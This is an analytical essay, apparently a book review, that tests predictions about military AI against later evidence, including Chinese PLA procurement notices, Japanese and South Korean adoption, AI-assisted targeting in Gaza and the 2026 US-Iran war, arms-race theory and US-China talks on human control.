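McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, assembled 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used language models to extract the bidders, winners and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They found 1,560 winning organisations. For closer study, they credited subsidiaries' contracts to parent companies and sorted the 338 organisations with at least two wins into three groups.

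| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts | Average contract | Contracts with no published price |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |

Nontraditional vendors are companies that report no state ownership. They made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but most of the money went to state firms. The state-owned electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, compared with 20 for iFlytek Digital, the most successful nontraditional vendor. Newer companies seem to do many of the small jobs, while the old defence industry keeps the larger ones.

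McFaul and colleagues observe that all three groups won a little over 60% of the contracts they bid for, which they say challenges the idea that state firms face little competition. But the comparison covers only organisations that had already won at least twice, and the notices list only the three most competitive bidders, so it is weak evidence of a typical newcomer's chances. The line between state and private firms is also blurred. iFlytek Digital counts as nontraditional, although it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, an AI company prominent in state surveillance, until iFlytek executives took ownership in 2021.

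For the 2026 study, Probasco and colleagues gathered more than 9,000 public requests for proposals from the same two years and read a large subset of them, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, sensing and targeting. The PLA asked for decision-support systems, which sort data and propose options to commanders, at every level from forecasting political unrest to choosing targets. One request was for a way to control more than 80 airborne assets simultaneously at distances of over 200 miles. Many others were about detecting American ships and submarines. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the projects were experiments and prototypes. The researchers add that the PLA may value decision support partly because it does not trust its own officers' judgement.

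This evidence supports Qi's argument fairly well. The requests are specific, which shows that the army knows what it wants and is using procurement to get it. But China's defence conglomerates have struggled to produce the technology for intelligentisation, so the PLA is looking to commercial suppliers. Some requests call for models from DeepSeek, a company founded in 2023, and others for chips designed by the American firms Nvidia and AMD. In those cases the market, including the foreign market, has shaped what the army can ask for. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 journal articles from 2020 to 2022 in which Chinese officers, engineers and academics discuss the obstacles to military AI, though they also see AI as a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it.

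The notices leave out a great deal. They exclude classified purchases, and the 2,090 contracts with a published price total $535.5 million over two years, against total military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2026 study found no requests for major weapons systems, but The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* describes a military parade in September 2025 that featured underwater drones, unmanned ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft designed to fly with piloted jets. Neither a parade nor a procurement notice establishes that a unit can use the equipment in combat. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to working systems that the PLA adopted.

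### Japan and South Korea as a pair

Hinata-Yamaguchi's chapter compares Japan and South Korea, which both face North Korea and China, are allied with the United States, and are running short of young recruits. They differ in law, recruitment, industry and politics. Japan has a pacifist constitution and volunteer forces, and many of its universities and civilian firms have long been reluctant to work with the military. South Korea conscripts men, and its large arms companies advertise their AI projects openly.

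At the RSIS workshop, Brian Waidelich, an analyst at CNA, argued that South Korea appears to have moved faster than Japan on military AI. If so, the threats and ageing populations that the two countries share may explain why both governments want military AI, but cannot easily explain the difference in pace. Waidelich pointed to South Korea's more centralised military decision-making, its use of trial units before wider adoption, and its firmer numerical targets. He thought public caution about military technology might also slow Japan, though he doubted that history alone was decisive.

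Japan's own documents support the picture of slow progress. The defence ministry announced its first basic policy on AI on 2 July 2024, according to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence for the Defence of Japan* (2025). In the policy, the ministry warned that it was at a crossroads between becoming an efficient organisation and an outdated one. A guideline on responsible AI in defence research followed in June 2025. Hinata-Yamaguchi (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Defence Planning*, explains that the guideline stresses human control and Japan's stated intention not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The guideline is also meant to reassure universities and companies that might work with the ministry, and to persuade allies that Japan can keep shared information safe after Chinese hackers broke into its defence network.

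Hinata-Yamaguchi calls Japan's progress "modest and incremental". Most of it has been institutional, and the technical work is still exploratory. He lists shortages of data centres, electricity and software specialists, as well as a cautious bureaucracy. The lack of recruits gives Japan a reason to automate, but also leaves it with too few people to run the new systems. He warns that AI should not become the main driver of defence planning, since buying it without reforming procedures and infrastructure could leave dangerous gaps.

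South Korea has more military AI in service. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, reports that front-line soldiers, including those of the 22nd Infantry Division, have AI to help them monitor camera footage, and that the army has upgraded its tactical command system to prepare for joint work by crewed and uncrewed vehicles. For 2026 the government set aside 142.7 billion won (roughly $100 million), four times the previous year's sum, for AI in areas such as command, intelligence analysis and target identification. In January 2026 the defence ministry created a deputy minister's post and a planning bureau to bring its scattered AI work together. The national AI committee's December 2025 plan called for a chief AI officer for defence and a defence AI law, to be enacted by mid-2026.

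These reforms complicate Waidelich's explanation. Choi writes that South Korean progress was slow because the ministry, the procurement agency, the services and research institutes all shared responsibility for AI. If South Korea pulled ahead of Japan under that arrangement, central control of AI does not explain its lead, though a centralised chain of command in general still might.

Japan's and South Korea's alliances with the United States also differ. Seoul aims to take over wartime command of its forces from the United States in 2028, and it is adding AI to the system through which the two allies command combined operations. Japan has no such deadline. The effect of conscription is harder to interpret, because a steady supply of conscripts can make soldiers seem cheap and weaken the case for automation, but a falling birth rate then shrinks the army almost automatically. Yoo (2026),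 reporting for the news service MLex, links Seoul's urgency to falling troop numbers and to the reported use of AI in recent conflicts.

The two countries differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters most. The comparison is more useful for ruling out explanations for the gap, and changes within each country may reveal more. For instance, if Japanese universities take on more defence work after the 2025 guideline, that would suggest their reluctance had been a constraint.

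### Announced projects and hidden ones

South Korea's plans also show how long it can take for an announced system to enter use. The ministry wants an "AI Staff Officer" model by 2028, and the military hopes to have the upgraded allied command system working by 2029. Hanwha's AI-guided attack drone has a target date of 2029, and Korea Aerospace Industries expects its AI pilot for the KF-21 fighter after 2030. Any of these could be delayed or cancelled. In Russia, official sources said in September 2022 that the defence ministry's innovation directorate was supporting more than 500 projects and that 222 were due for completion and use that year, but a project can be counted as complete without any soldier ever using the result.

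Secrecy biases the estimate in the opposite direction, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. China's public notices over-represent small software contracts open to commercial bidders, so larger and more sensitive programmes are the most likely to be missing. Russia does not publish its spending on defence AI, while South Korea announces budgets and contract awards. A count of documented projects would therefore partly measure each government's openness, and could rank South Korea above Russia for that reason alone.

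The Chinese requests that CSET studied are also no longer online, and Probasco and colleagues withhold references to individual documents because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot readily check the quotations. In Ukraine, investigators can take apart a captured Russian drone and examine its processor and software. This is better evidence than any strategy or tender, but it is available only because Russia is at war.

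## The book's outlook on arms competition, tested against later evidence

Raska and Bitzinger also ask what strategic impact military AI will have. The book and its contributors' related work suggest that each major power feels more need for AI because margins of technological superiority are narrowing, and that the technology spreads beyond the great powers because much of it comes from commercial firms. They suggest that decisions then become faster and people take less part in them, which strains arms control and strategic stability, the condition in which no state feels pressed to strike first in a crisis.

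Raska sets out most of this chain in the NIDS chapter, including whether China or Russia could cancel an American advantage. He is more guarded about the spread of the technology than his remarks on small states suggest, since he also writes that new military capabilities rarely spread evenly. He expects AI to create problems for arms control, but thinks work on safety and ethics could help revive it.

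In the subtitle of a chapter in Raska and Bitzinger's book, Nurkin calls AI and governance "Catalysts for Abounding National Security Risks in the Post-COVID-19 World", which suggests that the danger depends both on how governments manage technology and on the weapons they build.

The chapter by Rickli and Mantellassi covers military uses of AI and their implications for international security, and is the source of the division of expert opinion into enthusiasts (or optimists), pragmatists and deniers. A year later, in *The War in Ukraine*, Rickli and Mantellassi (2024) quoted the book's prediction of "a military-technology tsunami" and compared such expectations with the fighting. They concluded that technology could not decide a war on its own, and that Ukraine's second counter-offensive had needed tanks, mine-clearing equipment and trained troops, "not more AI". They warned that armed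 forces which overestimate AI may rush it into use and play down the risks. If they are right, AI could intensify competition without being especially disruptive, so its effect on competition and its disruptiveness need to be tested separately.

### Disruption in 25 countries

The broadest test of the claim of disruption is *The Very Long Game* (2024), a collection of 25 country studies edited by Heiko Borchert, Torben Schütz and Joseph Verbovszky. Unlike the chapters in Raska and Bitzinger's book, the studies all cover the same six subjects: how a country thinks about military AI, develops it, organises for it, funds it, fields it and trains people to use it. Readers can therefore compare countries on a single subject, such as how Estonia and Turkey field military AI.

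Hamilton and Hepworth's *Book Review* in the *Australian Army Journal* reports that most of the 25 countries treat AI as an enabler or force multiplier within their existing force structures. The introduction to the collection makes the stronger claim that none of them is a real disruptor. Nearly all of them concentrated on software that learns patterns from large amounts of data, and most wanted AI to assist people rather than replace them. The most common use was in uncrewed systems and reconnaissance, followed by target detection and data analysis. Almost half of the countries used AI for maintenance and logistics. Most were still running experiments or single projects, very few of which had become official procurement programmes.

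The introduction also acknowledges that the studies rely on public sources and interviews, and describe the position in late 2023 and early 2024. It adds that the summary sometimes treats a single project as a national priority, which can inflate its importance. Reported spending ranged from a few hundred thousand euros or dollars a year to nearly $5 billion in the United States, and definitions varied so much that the introduction calls a comparison by volume useless. It also calls the question of which nation is leading "quite misleading".

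Counting single projects as priorities would overstate how much armed forces had adopted, so doing so does not weaken the finding against disruption. The date of the snapshot is a more serious problem. *From Ukraine to Gaza* (Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde, 2024) cites the strategist Peter Singer's comparison of current wars with the Spanish Civil War, in which soldiers still dug trenches while tanks, radios and aircraft were beginning to appear. Someone who counted only the most common weapons in 1936 would have missed what mattered most for the next war.

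There are some signs of larger change. According to the introduction, two developments could transform warfare: software that understands context and consequences, and a relaxation of the rule that keeps a person in the loop. Hamilton and Hepworth note that, after the book came out, Ukraine said AI had helped some drones strike Russian airfields despite losing contact with their operators. That would be a step towards the second development, though a small one if people had already chosen the targets.

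The evidence up to early 2024 fits Raska's doubts about earlier revolutions in military affairs better than it fits the prediction of a tsunami. *The Very Long Game* uses his account of how military ideas spread, which ranges from copying others to developing new methods, and finds that copying prevails. The United States is the main model for its allies, and its rivals also study it closely. This supports Raska's framework more than his suggestion that this wave would be different.

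Independent criticism of Raska and Bitzinger's book is scarce. The *Insight Turkey* review article mainly repeats the book's account of the debate. The introduction to *The Very Long Game* lists the book among the comparative studies, but criticises most of the literature for neglecting how individual countries prepare for AI and build the organisations it requires. This criticism is mild and comes from a competing book, so it is little help in judging how well the individual chapters have stood up.

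### Wider use and continued dependence

Later evidence supports the claim that AI is spreading beyond the great powers more than it supports the claim of disruption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that patterns of digital warfare seen in Ukraine have also appeared in conflicts in Myanmar and the Middle East. Chatham House (2026) sees a trend towards a more "multipolar" AI race, driven partly by a boom in dual-use technology and by governments' pursuit of "sovereign AI", but finds that the United States and China still dominate AI development.

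Military AI spreads partly through purchases of foreign weapons. According to *The Very Long Game*, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom all obtain some of their military AI inside American or Israeli systems. A buyer may have little say in how the supplier adjusts the software, so a country can become more dependent as it gains AI-enabled weapons. More countries would then use military AI without control over it becoming more multipolar.

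### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Two recent wars offer evidence about speed and human involvement. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde describe several programs that the Israeli army used in Gaza. One of them, Habsora, identified buildings that might have a military use. According to the investigative newspaper *+972*, Lavender estimated how likely a person was to belong to an armed group, and Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a targeted person returned home.

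Lavender compared people's communications with those of known militants. Changing phones often counted as suspicious, but journalists, human rights activists and displaced families also did this. Officers reportedly spent only 20 seconds checking each person the software suggested, although it had an error rate of 10%. At those rates, a list of 1,000 people would contain about 100 wrong names and take less than six hours to check.

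A person still approved each target, so a rule requiring human involvement would have made little difference. Férey and de Roucy-Rochegonde also blame the pressure to retaliate after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and a targeting doctrine that accepted extensive civilian harm. More time for checking would have helped only if officers had the information and authority to reject a suggested target. Gaza is strong evidence that human control can exist in name only, but much weaker evidence about escalation between major powers, because Hamas had no comparable means of responding.

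The 2026 war between the United States and Iran is closer to the case the book discusses. On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that AI systems helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The White House reported 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Nimra Javed cites both statements in *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. She writes that the Maven Smart System reportedly combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications, and could then propose targets, assess the results of strikes and draw up new target lists.

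Neither statement establishes how many of the 13,000 targets AI helped to select. American forces reportedly hit more targets in the first four days than in six months of fighting the Islamic State, but this is weak evidence of AI's contribution because Iran has far more fixed targets, such as air defences, factories and military headquarters, than the Islamic State had. Cooper's account is good evidence that commanders value the speed. To measure what the software added, a researcher would need records of how long similar decisions took without it.

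Javed mainly argues that after such a war, if software can find targets faster, planners will want more missiles and drones to attack them, and their opponents will want larger reserves to survive the attacks. She cites the US Navy's request for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk cruise missile production after the war, but acknowledges that there is no evidence that AI caused the extra demand. Her argument is plausible, but the Navy would have needed to replace missiles used in an intense air war in any case, so its request is weak evidence that AI increases demand.

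Other researchers worry about how AI affects leaders' decisions to use force. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that AI decision support could change how leaders weigh the use of violence and lower the thresholds for it. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that an opaque recommendation can bias a leader towards acting, and that AI outside nuclear systems could leave less time for decisions in a nuclear crisis. The wars in Gaza and Iran make the loss of time more plausible, but they do not show whether leaders facing a nuclear-armed opponent would accept the same pace.

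In May 2026 the US Defense Department agreed to deploy commercial AI on its classified networks. Javed counts seven companies, while the White House fact sheet lists eight. The department had already used advanced decision support against Iran, so the agreements extended an existing practice. They are evidence that Washington wants more AI in sensitive military work, but a military that found the software useful might buy more even without a rival. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* identifies a danger specific to competition, that the rush to out-innovate an enemy could leave too little room for rigorous testing.

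### The dispute over the term "arms race"

In a classic arms race, two states build up comparable weapons in response to each other. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is among those who object that AI fits this model badly because it is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin (2022), in *A Force for the Future*, expect AI to affect how armed forces recruit, train, deploy and fight. A state cannot add up a rival's payroll programs, translation tools and drone guidance software the way it can count battleships.

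Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, describes AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. In his view, its effect on the military balance will depend on organisation, culture and doctrine as well as on the technology. A country could therefore spend twice as much on AI as its rival and gain less. Calling the competition a race may also encourage governments to copy each other's purchases when they would do better to reform their own procedures.

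The motives that *The Very Long Game* identifies are also evidence against a general arms race. Some countries want AI because of a particular threat and others because they fear falling behind, but most see it mainly as a way to improve their existing capabilities. The United States and China, however, are in the group driven by threats, and each regards the other as its main challenger. A race between those two could matter a great deal even if Spain and Canada took no part.

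Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, makes a strong case that such a race exists. Each country sees the other's new deployments as pressure and responds with equal or greater effort, so both could "win the race but lose security". Qi considers this worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which states seeking only to protect themselves end up threatening each other. Here both states also want to use AI to change the balance in their favour, so reassurance would solve only part of the problem.

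The general-purpose argument is right about AI as a whole, but it does not rule out an arms race in the weapons that AI makes more useful or more vulnerable, such as missiles, mobile launchers and decoys, which can all be counted. Black accepts the general-purpose view and still discusses the risk of an escalating race for advanced AI. "Arms race" seems a poor description of what most of the 25 countries are doing, but a reasonable one for parts of the US-China relationship.

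The risk is greatest where AI threatens a country's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how drones and sensors, linked by machine learning, might track mobile launchers on land or submarines passing through narrow waters. A government that feared losing these forces might prepare to launch on warning of an attack, or let local commanders decide when to fire. Qi calls this a "use it or lose it" dilemma.

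Horowitz nevertheless doubts that AI must make nuclear war more likely. Leaders usually want to keep control over escalation, and armed forces want systems that work. Software for detecting a nuclear attack would have to learn largely from simulations, because there are almost no real attacks to learn from. A cautious military therefore has good reason not to rely on it. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. Horowitz worries that a future officer who trusts AI too much might not question such a warning.

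Horowitz expects the danger to change over time. During a period of hype, people overestimate a technology and check it too little. Later they may trust it less than it deserves. The technology is safest when confidence in it matches its performance. He also argues that states which are sure they could retaliate have less reason to take risks with AI in their nuclear forces, which implies that smaller and more vulnerable arsenals deserve the most attention. Horowitz acknowledges that there is very little evidence yet about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems, so this remains a theory about incentives.

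### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The book's outlook implies that competition will make arms control harder, and US-China relations since 2024 provide an early test. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow and probably easy to make, since neither leader had an obvious reason to give up that control.

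The United States and China kept talking as they competed. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December article *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its own account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

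US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Bessent's version would cover decisions about conventional strikes as well as nuclear weapons. China's broad wording is compatible with his version but does not commit China to any particular military procedure.

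An incident channel could be useful even without limits on weapons. In June, before these talks, Qi proposed that such a channel should help each side establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, faked or spreading. The two sides would quickly exchange a few facts, including when the incident happened, which sector it affected and what they had done to contain it, and leave blame for later. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Neither proposal requires a country to reveal its algorithms, which makes both more realistic than a treaty that depends on inspecting software.

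So far, the evidence only partly supports the book's pessimism. The two governments have discussed AI despite their competition, but the commitments they have announced contain no verifiable limit on its military use. A rule on human involvement would also need to specify how much is enough, since an officer who spends 20 seconds approving a target is technically involved in the decision.
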